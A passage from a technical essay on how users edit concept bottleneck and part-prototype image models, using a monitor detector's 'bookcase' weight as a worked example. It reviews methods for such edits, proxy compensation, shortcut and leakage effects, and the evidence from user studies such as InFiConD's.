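A correction can also go into the training data, without changing the loss. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), the model shows the user a prediction and the inputs behind it. If the prediction is right but relies on an irrelevant input, the software adds copies of the example with that input changed but the label kept the same. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies only the correct label. For the wall of books, she would answer "no monitor" but could not object to the bookcase.

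Making such copies would be easy in InFiConD because the software would only have to change a stored score. For photograph A, the monitor on a stand, it could add two copies with bookcase scores of 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.1, and label both with the teacher's probability for the original. The student's z would be 0.011 for the original but 0.091 and 0.171 for the copies. The student can give all three the same answer only if its bookcase weight is zero.

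If the labels are a plain yes or no, training on copies of monitor photographs with high bookcase scores could raise the bookcase weight, because the copies add more high bookcase scores to the "monitor" class. The software would also have to vary the bookcase score in photographs without monitors, so that the score no longer helps to tell the two groups apart.

Teso and Kersting show that for a support vector machine, enough copies approximate a hard constraint that sets the irrelevant weight to zero. They also tried the method with a neural network that scored 97.8% on its training pictures of clothing but only 48.2% on test pictures. One copy per irrelevant input raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%, close to the 85.3% they got by penalising slopes. Training accuracy fell to 92.4% with five copies, so someone who checked only training accuracy would have thought the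 corrections made the model worse.

A mistaken correction adds false training examples, such as a photograph of a monitor with its "CRT screen" score changed to zero. These examples are easy to find and delete before retraining, but it may be hard to trace how an old limit affected the other weights.

Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested corrections from real people. They gave 43 participants, none with a background in computer science, up to twelve minutes to highlight useful text in 24 messages on four topics. One method combined rescaled word counts with made-up documents that each contained a single highlighted feature. Another kept the original messages but weighted them differently. If a new message contained a word the participant had linked to medicine, the medical training messages counted for more.

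Using everything the participants had highlighted improved both methods on average, but by less than using words chosen by a program with access to all the labels. Some participants' highlights made the classifier worse, and the largest losses came from the method that used made-up documents. That method was also more sensitive to the weight given to the feedback, which is hard to tune with only a few labelled messages.

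The words participants found useful also differed from those the software ranked highly. Its top-ranked word for medicine was "writes", which no participant picked. About 40% of what participants highlighted, such as phrases and punctuation, wasn't in the classifier's vocabulary. Wong and colleagues' software could add these as new features, but a user of InFiConD can only adjust the 584 concepts already on its list.

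### Forgetting part of a picture

Some image models, such as part-prototype networks, have no list of concepts. A part-prototype network learns image parts, such as a bird's head, from its training pictures and classifies a new picture by how closely its regions match those parts. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets a user inspect each part alongside the pictures that match it best, and mark it as misleading or worth keeping. The software cuts the misleading region out of the picture and adds that cutout to a set of forbidden examples, for one class or for all classes. For instance, a user might forbid snow as evidence of a wolf but allow it as evidence of winter.

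Fine-tuning then minimises

usual loss + λ₁ × (strongest match to a forbidden example) − λ₂ × (weakest match to an approved example)

with both matches averaged over the classes. One of the matching formulas is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two parts in the network's internal space. With γ = 1, the match is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2, so the penalty has little effect once a part has moved well away from the forbidden example. This edit changes what the network looks for, while most of the other methods change how much a fixed concept counts.

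Bontempelli and colleagues began with a hard constraint that required the new network to avoid everything forbidden while staying as close as possible to the old one. They replaced it with the penalty because the constraint made optimisation difficult. The forbidden examples stay in the loss in later rounds, which discourages the network from relearning them, and the approved ones help it retain good parts. If a user forbids a useful part by mistake, every later round also pushes the network away from it. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that malicious users could corrupt a model this way and suggest allowing only trusted people to edit, which wouldn't prevent honest mistakes.

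### Estimating the retrained model

Retraining some concept models takes hours. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a formula to estimate the model that retraining would produce. The method handles deleting a concept from the training data, correcting concept labels and deleting whole examples. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends it to adding new examples.

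The formula uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would shift if its training data changed:

new weights ≈ old weights − H⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the loss at the old weights after the data have changed, and H is the loss's curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose that after the software deletes "bookcase", the loss has a slope of −0.03 and a curvature of 0.5 in the direction of the "CRT screen" weight. Considering that weight alone, the estimated new weight is 0.165 + 0.03/0.5 = 0.225. A real model has many weights, and H also includes their interactions.

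The full procedure takes two steps because deleting or relabelling a concept also changes the part of the model that produces the concept scores. The software first estimates the new scoring model, then uses its scores to estimate the new final weights. In a system like InFiConD, where the scores come from a fixed CLIP model, only the final weights would need updating.

The estimate is exact if the loss is quadratic, because the curvature is then the same everywhere, but the curvature of cross-entropy changes with the weights. In a linear yes-or-no model, a photograph's contribution to the curvature is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and 0.09 when s is 0.9. A large edit can therefore move the weights to a region where the original curvature is no longer accurate. An L1 penalty like InFiConD's is also a problem because it has a kink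 at zero, where its curvature is undefined.

H may also have no usable inverse. Deleting "bookcase" sets its score to zero in every photograph, so the loss no longer depends on its weight. Deep networks have other directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number to the curvature. With damping of 0.1, the step for "CRT screen" shrinks from 0.06 to 0.05. In a nearly flat direction, with a slope of −0.002 and a curvature of 0.01, the step shrinks from 0.2 to 0.018. Damping prevents overly large steps, but it can also shrink a large change that actual retraining would have made.

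In tests, the estimates came close to the results of retraining. When Lin and colleagues corrected concept labels in a model that grades knee x-rays, the estimate took 2.36 minutes and gave an F1 score of 0.881, while retraining took 298 minutes and gave 0.883. After they deleted one concept, F1 was 0.841 with the estimate and 0.845 with retraining. On bird photographs, the gap between the two methods widened slightly as the number of deleted concepts rose from two to 20. The gap stayed roughly constant over ten rounds of edits, each starting from the previous estimate.

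These figures measure how closely the formula matches retraining, not whether deleting the concept was wise. When Lin and colleagues deleted the ten most influential bird concepts, F1 fell by more than 0.025. The method also deletes a concept entirely, while a user who chooses "rely less" only wants to reduce its influence. InFiConD already retrains quickly, so it would gain little from the extra speed.

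### The same request in each method

The table shows what "rely less on bookcase" would become in each method, and what would happen if bookcases were in fact useful evidence. The ceiling is based on an original weight of 0.20 and InFiConD's 2023 factor of 0.9.

| Method | What the request becomes | What is guaranteed | If the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the weight | Keep the weight at or below 0.18 | The ceiling | The ceiling holds whatever the data show |
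| Ranking | Reward a higher weight for "television stand" than for "bookcase" | Only the outer limits on ranked weights | Strong data can restore the old order |
| Sensitivity penalty | Add a cost when the bookcase score affects predictions | Nothing | Strong data can outweigh the cost, unless λ is very high |
| Expected predictions | Aim for monitors in 30% of photographs with bookcases | Nothing | The detector may miss monitors near bookcases |
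| Altered examples | Add copies with different bookcase scores | Nothing | The copies mislead training until someone deletes them |
| Forbidden parts | Penalise parts that resemble a cut-out bookcase | Nothing | The network may lose a useful part |
| Estimated retraining | Estimate the weights without "bookcase" | The concept is gone | Accuracy falls about as far as it would after retraining |

### When the user and the data disagree

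A hard limit keeps a concept's weight within bounds, but retraining can bring back the old behaviour through another concept. Suppose the user caps the bookcase weight at 0.10, half its original value. Photograph B has a bookcase score of 0.9, so its z falls from 0.008 to −0.082 and the detector correctly rejects it. Now suppose the list also contains "bookshelf", which also scores 0.9 in this photograph and has a weight of zero. If retraining raises that weight to 0.10, z returns to 0.008 and the detector makes the same mistake, although the cap still holds.

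A penalty allows the data to overrule the user. Suppose the fit to the data is best at a bookcase weight of 0.20 and worsens as k(w − 0.20)², where k grows with the number of photographs. Adding a penalty of λw² gives a final weight of

w = 0.20 × k / (k + λ)

If λ equals k, the weight is 0.10, the same as under the cap. With the same λ and ten times as many photographs, the weight rises to 0.182. With a hundred times as many, it rises to 0.198, so the user's request has almost no effect, while the cap would still hold the weight at 0.10.

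Letting the data outweigh the user's judgement makes sense if the user was only guessing. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty partly because human annotations can be imprecise. But more data don't help if they all contain the same flaw. A million images of digits, each with a grey square that gives away the label, would only push the model further towards using the square. A hard limit is better when the user knows something that can't be learned from the data, or when the law forbids using a concept at all. Teso and colleagues also list always honouring feedback among their design principles, because people may stop giving feedback if the system ignores it. A system that uses penalties could at least report how far the weight moved.

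The user's knowledge helps most when data are scarce. Many different models can fit a small training set, and a correct constraint rules out some of the bad ones without needing more examples. If the data already rule those models out, the constraint adds little. A wrong constraint that the model must satisfy may exclude the best model, and more data can't correct that.

Ross and colleagues measured how many fewer training examples a model needs with such guidance, using small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and three pixels at the top were all different colours. Neither was true of the other class. Without guidance, their network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When they penalised it for relying on any pixel except the corners, it needed fewer than 100. But when they penalised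 it only for relying on the corners, accuracy was lower than without guidance until the training set was large enough. The two rules were equally reliable, but the one for the top pixels may have been harder to learn, since three different colours drawn from four can appear in 24 arrangements and matching corners in only four.

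## What happens to the other concepts when one is held?

When a limit holds one concept's weight, the other weights can make up for some of what that weight no longer does, as "bookshelf" did for "bookcase" in the earlier example. This compensation can reduce the damage from a clumsy edit, but it can also hide that damage.

### Two concepts and one held weight

Two concepts are enough to work out the size of the effect. Let x₁ be the score for "CRT screen" and x₂ the score for "television stand", both standardised (rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Their correlation r is then the average of x₁ × x₂. It is close to 1 if the two scores nearly always rise and fall together, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

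Suppose the model has to predict a number whose true formula is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and its own formula is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Squaring the difference and averaging over the photographs gives

added error = (a₁ − w₁)² + (a₂ − w₂)² + 2r(a₁ − w₁)(a₂ − w₂)

This comes on top of any error that even the true weights would make. Now fix w₁ at some value c, so that training can change only w₂. The error is lowest where its slope in w₂ is zero, which happens at

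w₂ = a₂ + r(a₁ − c)

Putting that value back into the first formula gives

added error = (a₁ − c)²(1 − r²)

So the free weight gains a fraction r of what the held weight lost. It doesn't change when r is 0, but as r approaches 1 it makes up for almost all of what was lost, and the added error almost disappears. These formulas are only approximate for a detector trained with cross-entropy, but correlated concepts can still replace each other.

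### A mistaken edit and a correct one

Suppose r = 0.9, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, so only the screen matters. The stand is a proxy concept, meaning that it tends to occur with the screen and can substitute for it. The two go together in photographs of living rooms. A furniture shop has many stands but few screens, so assume the correlation there is 0.

If a user mistakenly caps the screen's weight at 0.5, retraining raises the stand's weight from 0 to 0.45. The added error is 0.0475 in living rooms and 0.4525 in the shop. Overwriting the screen's weight without retraining would have added an error of 0.25 in both places. Compared with overwriting, retraining cuts the added error by 81% on the familiar living-room photographs and raises it by 81% in the shop.

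For the correct edit, start with a model that has a weight of 0.5 on each concept. Brief training can produce such a split. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent learns the sum of these two weights 19 times as fast as their difference, so they soon add up to 1 but take much longer to separate. The user holds the stand at 0.1, and retraining raises the screen to 0.91. (If 0.1 were only a ceiling, full retraining would go further and take the stand to 0.)

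| Model | Screen | Stand | Added error, living rooms | Added error, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken edit: screen capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |
| Briefly trained model, no edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Correct edit: stand held at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.0181 |

The two edited models differ by 0.43 in the shop but by 0.046 in living rooms, which is less than 5% of the variation in the number they predict. A small validation set of living rooms could easily fail to show this difference.

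The familiar data can also make a good edit look bad. The correct edit lowered the error in living rooms because the model had not finished learning the truth. InFiConD instead retrains the student to match its teacher's answers. If the teacher gives each concept a weight of 0.5, a fully trained student will too. Holding the stand's weight at 0.1 then raises the screen's to 0.86, and the student's mismatch with the teacher rises from 0 to 0.0304. Its error against the truth in the shop falls from 0.5 to 0.0296. Someone comparing the student with its teacher on living rooms would see a small mismatch after this edit and a similar one, 0.0475, after the mistaken cap.

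### The price of an edit

In optimisation, every limit has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the error would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. It works as the price of an edit. For the cap on the screen it is

2(a₁ − c)(1 − r²) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.19

Raising the cap from 0.50 to 0.51 would therefore reduce the error by about 0.0019. Software can calculate this reduction with little extra computation from the slope of the loss with respect to the held weight after retraining. Loosening a limit has no effect on the error if the weight would have stayed within it anyway.

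A price can be low for two reasons. The cap may be close to the value the weight would have taken without it, so (a₁ − c) is small and the edit changed little. Or another concept may be a near-perfect substitute, so (1 − r²) is small. If the correlation between screen and stand were 0.99, the price would drop from 0.19 to 0.02, but the added error in the shop would rise from 0.4525 to 0.495. A low price therefore shows that the model can fit the familiar data without more of this concept, but not that the concept was unimportant.

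A high price isn't proof of a mistake either. In the example with the flawed teacher, the price of holding the stand at 0.1 is 0.152, not far below the price of the mistaken cap. The price is more informative alongside the weights that moved. If the price is low and the other weights have barely changed, the edit probably did very little. If the stand's weight has jumped from 0 to 0.45, the model is using it as a substitute, and the user has to judge whether that makes sense.

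Skirzyński and colleagues tested a wrong limit of this kind on pictures of robots, where they knew the true rule linking body parts to robot type. They required the weight on "has knees" to be at least zero, although the true weight was negative, so the weight was zero after training. Training accuracy was 91.5% with the limit and 93.0% without it, so the edit would have passed an ordinary accuracy check.

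The limited model was at first more accurate on new pictures, because the software that scored the concepts detected knees no better than chance. But when the researchers replaced the scores with the true values, the limited model gained only 1 to 2 points and the unrestricted one gained about 8, which put the unrestricted model ahead. So the same edit helped a model that runs alone but hurt one whose users correct its scores.

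### Proxies on a long list

With hundreds of concepts, r² in these formulas becomes the share of the held concept's variation that all the others can predict together. That share can be large even when a user searching the list would find no single concept that looks like a substitute. For example, ten concepts that are uncorrelated with each other, but each have a correlation of only 0.3 with the held one, together predict 90% of its variation.

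Obvious proxies are common too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that the highest-ranked concepts for a task often overlap, such as "has wings" and "flight capable". Their method orders concepts by how informative each is about the answer, minus its average overlap with the concepts already chosen. They use this order to spare experts from checking near-duplicates, but a designer could also use the overlap figures to suggest which concepts a user should edit together.

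Editing a group also makes mistakes easier to see. If the user who capped the screen at 0.5 had also held the stand at 0, nothing could have compensated for the cap, and the added error in living rooms would have been 0.25, about five times what it was with the stand free.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built photographs with two shortcuts by pasting cars onto urban or country backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The task was to tell urban types of car, such as sedans, from country types, such as trucks. The background and the object each matched the car's type in 95% of the training photographs.

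Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on photographs with the same mix. Accuracy fell by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, about 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were. The researchers then gave several training methods labels for the object alone, so that the methods could correct for that shortcut. One method, which resamples the training photographs, eliminated the drop for misleading objects but increased the drop for misleading backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2. Retraining only the final layer, which is closer to editing a linear student, had milder effects. It reduced the drop for objects from 11.0 points to 8.6 and increased the drop for backgrounds from 15.4 to 19.1.

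With labels for both shortcuts, the methods reduced both drops in accuracy. In the most even result, no drop was larger than 2.2 points, though accuracy on familiar photographs was only 89.0%. Someone has to know about both shortcuts before they can be labeled. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids shortcuts people already knew about.

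*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) illustrates the effect with a single training example, in which one genuine input and two spurious ones all equal 1 and the target is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly, and training picks the smallest, which is 2/3 on each input. If the user deletes one spurious input, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on each of the other two, so the weight on the remaining spurious input rises as much as the weight on the genuine one.

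Accuracy can also fall when the model does not compensate by relying more on other concepts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses models that sort birds into two classes, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bird itself contributes 2 to the right answer, the background contributes 4 when it fits and −4 when it misleads, and the watermark contributes 3 or −3. A photograph with a fitting background and a misleading watermark scores 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, so the model gets it right because the background happens to offset the watermark. If training teaches the model to ignore backgrounds, the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model gets it wrong, although the watermark counts for no more than before.

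When both shortcuts mislead, the same change raises the score from −5 to −1. Alavi proves for a simple linear model that accuracy on the worst-off group never falls as training neutralises more shortcuts, even though other groups can lose. A network trained on composite bird photographs behaved this way:

| Shortcuts neutralised | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst-off group |
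|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Someone editing concepts can see compensation in the list of weights, because another concept's weight has risen. They may miss lost support, though, because the only weight that changes may be the one they asked to change.

Alavi also found that shortcuts are easy to miss when there are many. In a test with eight, changing any one of them rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three out of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's underlying score found all eight. For the monitor detector, the equivalent is to watch z as well as the answer when testing whether bookcases still matter.

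### Small average losses and large group losses

Khani and Liang trained networks to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One network received the photograph and a label for earrings, and the other received only the photograph. Dropping the earrings label lowered average accuracy by a single point, from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the groups moved much further and in different directions:

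| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Some of this is expected, since earrings had been a good guide for people wearing both and a bad one for people wearing only one. But Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can hurt even when it adds no information, if there are fewer training examples than features.

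In their smallest example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Without s, training puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, since nothing in the example shows that z₂ matters. With s, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which amounts to 2 on z₁ and α on z₂. If α is 2, the spurious feature gives z₂ exactly the right weight, so removing it does harm. If α is −2, removing it helps. The training example is the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from it which case applies.

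Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy by using the first network to label 50,000 more photographs, then training a network without the earrings label to match its predictions. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy. In their linear analysis, the new model's predictions become identical to the old one's given enough of these extra examples, because the remaining features can reconstruct the missing one.

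They count this as a success, since the new model no longer needs the earrings label. A user who wanted bookcases to matter less would not, because every prediction would stay the same even with the bookcase weight gone. InFiConD has this risk because Huang and colleagues retrain each edited student towards the same unedited teacher. How much of the edit's effect is undone depends on how well the other 583 scores can reproduce the bookcase score.

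### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers use the word leakage when a concept's score contains information beyond the concept it is named for, like the "curved beak" score that could track a bird's species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, a score contains more information about the final answer than the true concept would. In interconcept leakage, the extra information is about other concepts. The paper describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and spread is not one of the concepts, training can encode signs of it in the tumour-grade score.

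Their measure of the first kind compares the score ĉ with the true concept c:

leakage = [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer y. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy and the other fell 67 points short of the accuracy those values should allow. The second model's training had put a tenth as much weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Other causes of leakage include an incomplete list of concepts and scores that can take any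 value for a yes-or-no concept.

Because of leakage, a concept whose weight has been lowered can still influence the prediction through other concepts' scores. Suppose the user lowers the bookcase weight from 0.20 to 0.10, and ten other scores each rise by 0.1 whenever the bookcase score rises by 1. Retraining can raise each of their weights by 0.1, which restores 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10 of bookcase influence. The bookcase weight stays at its cap, and each of the ten changes looks minor. The ten concepts may have no sensible connection with bookcases, so their names wouldn't reveal the problem. Enouen and Galhotra give this as one reason deleting a concept may not end its influence. Their method uses the deleted concept's scores to create an extra label for the training examples, so that retraining can counteract the concept wherever traces of it remain.

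In InFiConD, CLIP fixes the scores before the student's training starts, so training can't encode the answer in them as it did in the shapes experiment. But CLIP's scores can already contain information beyond the concepts themselves. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues tested a model whose concept labels came from CLIP, and correcting the scores reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to as low as 53.6%. Across their automatically built concept sets, rounding each score to the model's own yes-or-no prediction lowered accuracy about as much, even though it changed none of those predictions, because the models had been relying on the fine detail of the scores.

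Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final step would close that route, but it would also lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model needs some way to use what they leave out. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unnamed inputs reached 73.3%. Correcting the second model's concept scores still improved its predictions. The two models also ranked the named concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs for a species, about as many as two leak-free models shared with each other.

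This is good evidence that leakage needn't spoil test-time interventions. It's weaker evidence about concept edits, because Espinosa Zarlenga didn't cap a weight and retrain, and a retrained model could use any of the 500 unnamed inputs as a substitute for a capped concept. The paper states a condition that would help: the useful information about a concept should stay in that concept's own part of the model. It adds that training for this directly is usually impractical, but that an extra penalty on wrong answers when the model receives the true concept values seems to encourage it.

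The condition is hard to check in a system like InFiConD, because Parisini and colleagues' measure requires true labels for every concept, and systems built on CLIP work without them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data. A cruder check is to erase the bookcase from some photographs, recompute all 584 scores and measure how much z changes, which captures the bookcase's influence through all of the scores. Even without leakage, retraining could make the model use the sofa score as a proxy for the bookcase, because sofas tend to appear in the same rooms as bookcases.

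## Do concept edits make models better?

In several experiments, people have improved models by editing concepts. The clearest gains came when a model had learned a misleading pattern from a few hundred photographs and researchers then tested it on photographs without that pattern. The evidence for InFiConD is weaker because its user study had no comparison condition and participants could not finish until they had succeeded.

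### The InFiConD user study

Huang and colleagues recruited ten graduate students in computer science, none of them an expert in distillation. Each participant edited the student model for bicycles and then the one for TV monitors. A task ended when the student model performed at least as well as its teacher, Q2L. All ten finished both tasks. The 2023 and 2026 papers give the same timings and quote the same remarks, so they describe the same study.

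| | Bicycle | TV monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average rounds of editing | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Average gain | 1.91% | 2.04% |

Participants could finish only by succeeding, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence that the edits help. The stopping rule may also have determined the size of the bicycle gain. In a worked scenario, Huang and colleagues put the bicycle model 1.89 points of average precision behind Q2L at the start. If participants began with that same model and stopped as soon as it caught up, they would all gain slightly more than 1.89 points. The 1.91-point gain would then mostly reflect the original gap.

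The number of rounds is more informative. If each round had the same chance of passing the teacher by luck, an average of 4.5 rounds would come with a standard deviation of about 4, because some people would succeed at once and others would need ten tries. The reported standard deviation is 0.5, so something was improving the models at a steady rate. It could have been the edits, but every round also trained the model further, and the extra training might have closed the gap without the edits.

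Huang and colleagues don't compare their edited models with models retrained without edits or with random edits, and they leave tests against other techniques to future work. The student models for sheep, birds and horses already beat the teacher before anyone edited them, which makes beating the teacher weaker evidence that edits help. For sheep, the unedited student's average precision was 96.25%, against the teacher's 95.31%.

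Participants also had help that didn't depend on what they knew about bicycles. A chart beside each concept shows how performance would change if the concept's weight went up or down, and a program could follow these charts without information about what the concepts mean. In the bicycle scenario, a fictional user at first leaves "wheel" alone partly because its chart shows no gain.

### How many photographs did the edits fix?

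Huang and colleagues don't mention a separate test set, and their gains may come from very few photographs. In the bicycle scenario, the student model at first misses 8.06% more of the bicycle photographs than Q2L does, and 3.23% more after one edit. Those percentages are consistent with a drop from five photographs to two, out of 62. The 4.08% gap for TV monitors is consistent with two photographs out of 49, and the 9.62% gap for sofas with five out of 52.

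These counts are inferred from the rounded percentages, since the paper doesn't give the number of photographs in each class. Larger totals are also possible, such as ten out of 124 for bicycles. No single total below 200 fits all the dog percentages (9.09, 7.92, 5.94 and 3.74), so either the calculation is more complicated or some of the figures are wrong.

If there are 62 bicycle photographs, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises average precision by about 1/62, or 1.6 points. A gain of 1.91 points could therefore come from one or two photographs, or from small shifts in many. Totals this small would also suggest that the interface scores edits on the 1,449 validation photographs. In that case, participants chose their edits using the same photographs used to judge their success, and some of the gain might disappear on new photographs.

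### What the scenarios add

In the scenarios, which cover harder classes than the user study, both models improve but remain well behind Q2L. The sofa model starts at 60% average precision, 17 points behind Q2L, and reaches 67% after 14 rounds. The dog model goes from 90.72% to 94% in eight rounds, while Q2L scores 99.94%. These are demonstrations by the system's designers, who chose the classes and the edits, and they are missing the same comparisons as the user study.

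Much of the improvement comes from uptuning the concept that names the class, or a close synonym. Uptuning "bicycle" for the bicycle class adds 1.83 of the 1.95 points the whole scenario gains. Uptuning "dog" for dogs adds 2.02 points, and uptuning "sofa" and "armchair" for sofas adds 2.10. CLIP's score for "dog" is already a rough dog detector, so this edit makes the student model rely more on a detector it had before. That may well be useful, but the user doesn't need any special knowledge of dogs to make the edit.

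Judgements about misleading concepts help less, at least for bicycles. Three more rounds, which downtune "shop", "runway", "meat" and other concepts and also uptune "wheel", add 0.07, 0.03 and 0.10 points. Some downtunes are also debatable. For sofas, the fictional user marks "pillow" as irrelevant, although many sofas have pillows.

### Editing without seeing the score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a user study that avoids several of these problems. Their 30 volunteers, from an intended audience of machine-learning practitioners and researchers, saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios, so they couldn't keep trying until the score went up. The researchers also compared the volunteers' choices with random ones.

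The volunteers edited post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to a network that someone has already trained. The network turns a photograph x into a list of numbers f(x), and each concept needs a vector c in the same space. To find the vector for "stripes", one can train a linear classifier on 50 pairs of photographs with and without stripes, and take the direction at right angles to its boundary. CLIP's text vector for the word also works, and the user study used that option. The concept's score is then

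score = f(x) · c / ‖c‖²

and a sparse linear model predicts the class from the scores. If the concepts miss too much, a hybrid version adds a second linear model that works directly on f(x). On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. The drawback is that a misleading pattern can survive in the added part after a user deletes the concept.

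Each scenario had five classes, with 50 training photographs per class. In one class, every training photograph also contained something misleading. For example, every keyboard appeared with a cat in training, but the test photographs of keyboards had no cats. Volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and ticked the ones to delete. The software then set those weights to zero without retraining the model. Volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per scenario.

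| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | Same, hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Volunteers' deletions | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy deletions | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on photographs from the test conditions | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The random deletions removed as many concepts as the volunteers did, so the volunteers' gain came from which concepts they chose. The greedy method chose each deletion by its effect on accuracy under the test conditions, which a real user wouldn't know. Each of the 30 volunteers raised average accuracy across the scenarios, but only eight raised it in every scenario. Accuracy over all five classes, averaged over the scenarios, rose from 80.3% to 82.2%. A gain of 9.9 points in one class out of five would produce about that much improvement, so the other four classes seem not to have suffered overall.

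### A failed replication

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues tried to repeat this work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They confirmed that the models perform well and don't need labelled concepts, but they couldn't reproduce the benefit of editing. In their own user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% after users deleted concepts, compared with 74.1% after random deletions and 74.7% after greedy ones.

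Poor judgement by the users can't be the whole explanation, since even the greedy deletions did harm. Midavaine and colleagues found details and code missing from the original work, so their setup may have differed. Their starting accuracy was also much higher than 62.0%, although the two figures may not cover the same classes.

Later experiments suggest that deleting misleading concepts can make a model less accurate. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeats the deletion test on six shifts from MetaShift, the collection of photographs that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used. Deleting the misleading concepts lowered a linear model's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1%, and none of the six cases improved. In one case, most training photographs of beds contained cats, while the test photographs of beds contained dogs. Deleting "cat" reduced accuracy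 on beds from 78% to zero.

These models choose the class with the highest total score. Deleting a large positive weight on "cat" may lower the total for "bed" in every photograph, because even a photograph without a cat can have a cat score above zero. The totals for the other classes stay the same, so the model may choose "bed" less often. The monitor detector had the same problem and stopped finding monitors after its "bookcase" weight went to zero. Rescaling the remaining weights or retraining can correct the balance, but a user who only ticks boxes depends on the software to do this.

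### Turning a deletion into training signals

Enouen and Galhotra tested how much the choice of retraining method matters. They asked six people to mark misleading concepts, then ran several retraining methods with the same marks. Their own method, CBDebug, uses the marks to change how much each training example counts.

Suppose a user marks "bookcase" as misleading for the monitor detector. The software already has a bookcase score for every photograph, so nobody has to label the photographs one by one. It makes a copy of the data in which the monitor labels are shuffled, which breaks any link between monitors and bookcases. A small classifier then estimates η, the probability that a given combination of label and bookcase score came from the shuffled copy. The weight of each photograph is

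u = η / (1 − η)

With 100 made-up photographs, and treating a bookcase as simply present or absent, the weights would be:

| Photograph contains | Original number | Expected number after shuffling | η | Weight u | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and bookcase | 40 | 25 | 0.385 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Monitor only | 10 | 25 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Bookcase only | 10 | 25 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 25 |
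| Neither | 40 | 25 | 0.385 | 0.625 | 25 |

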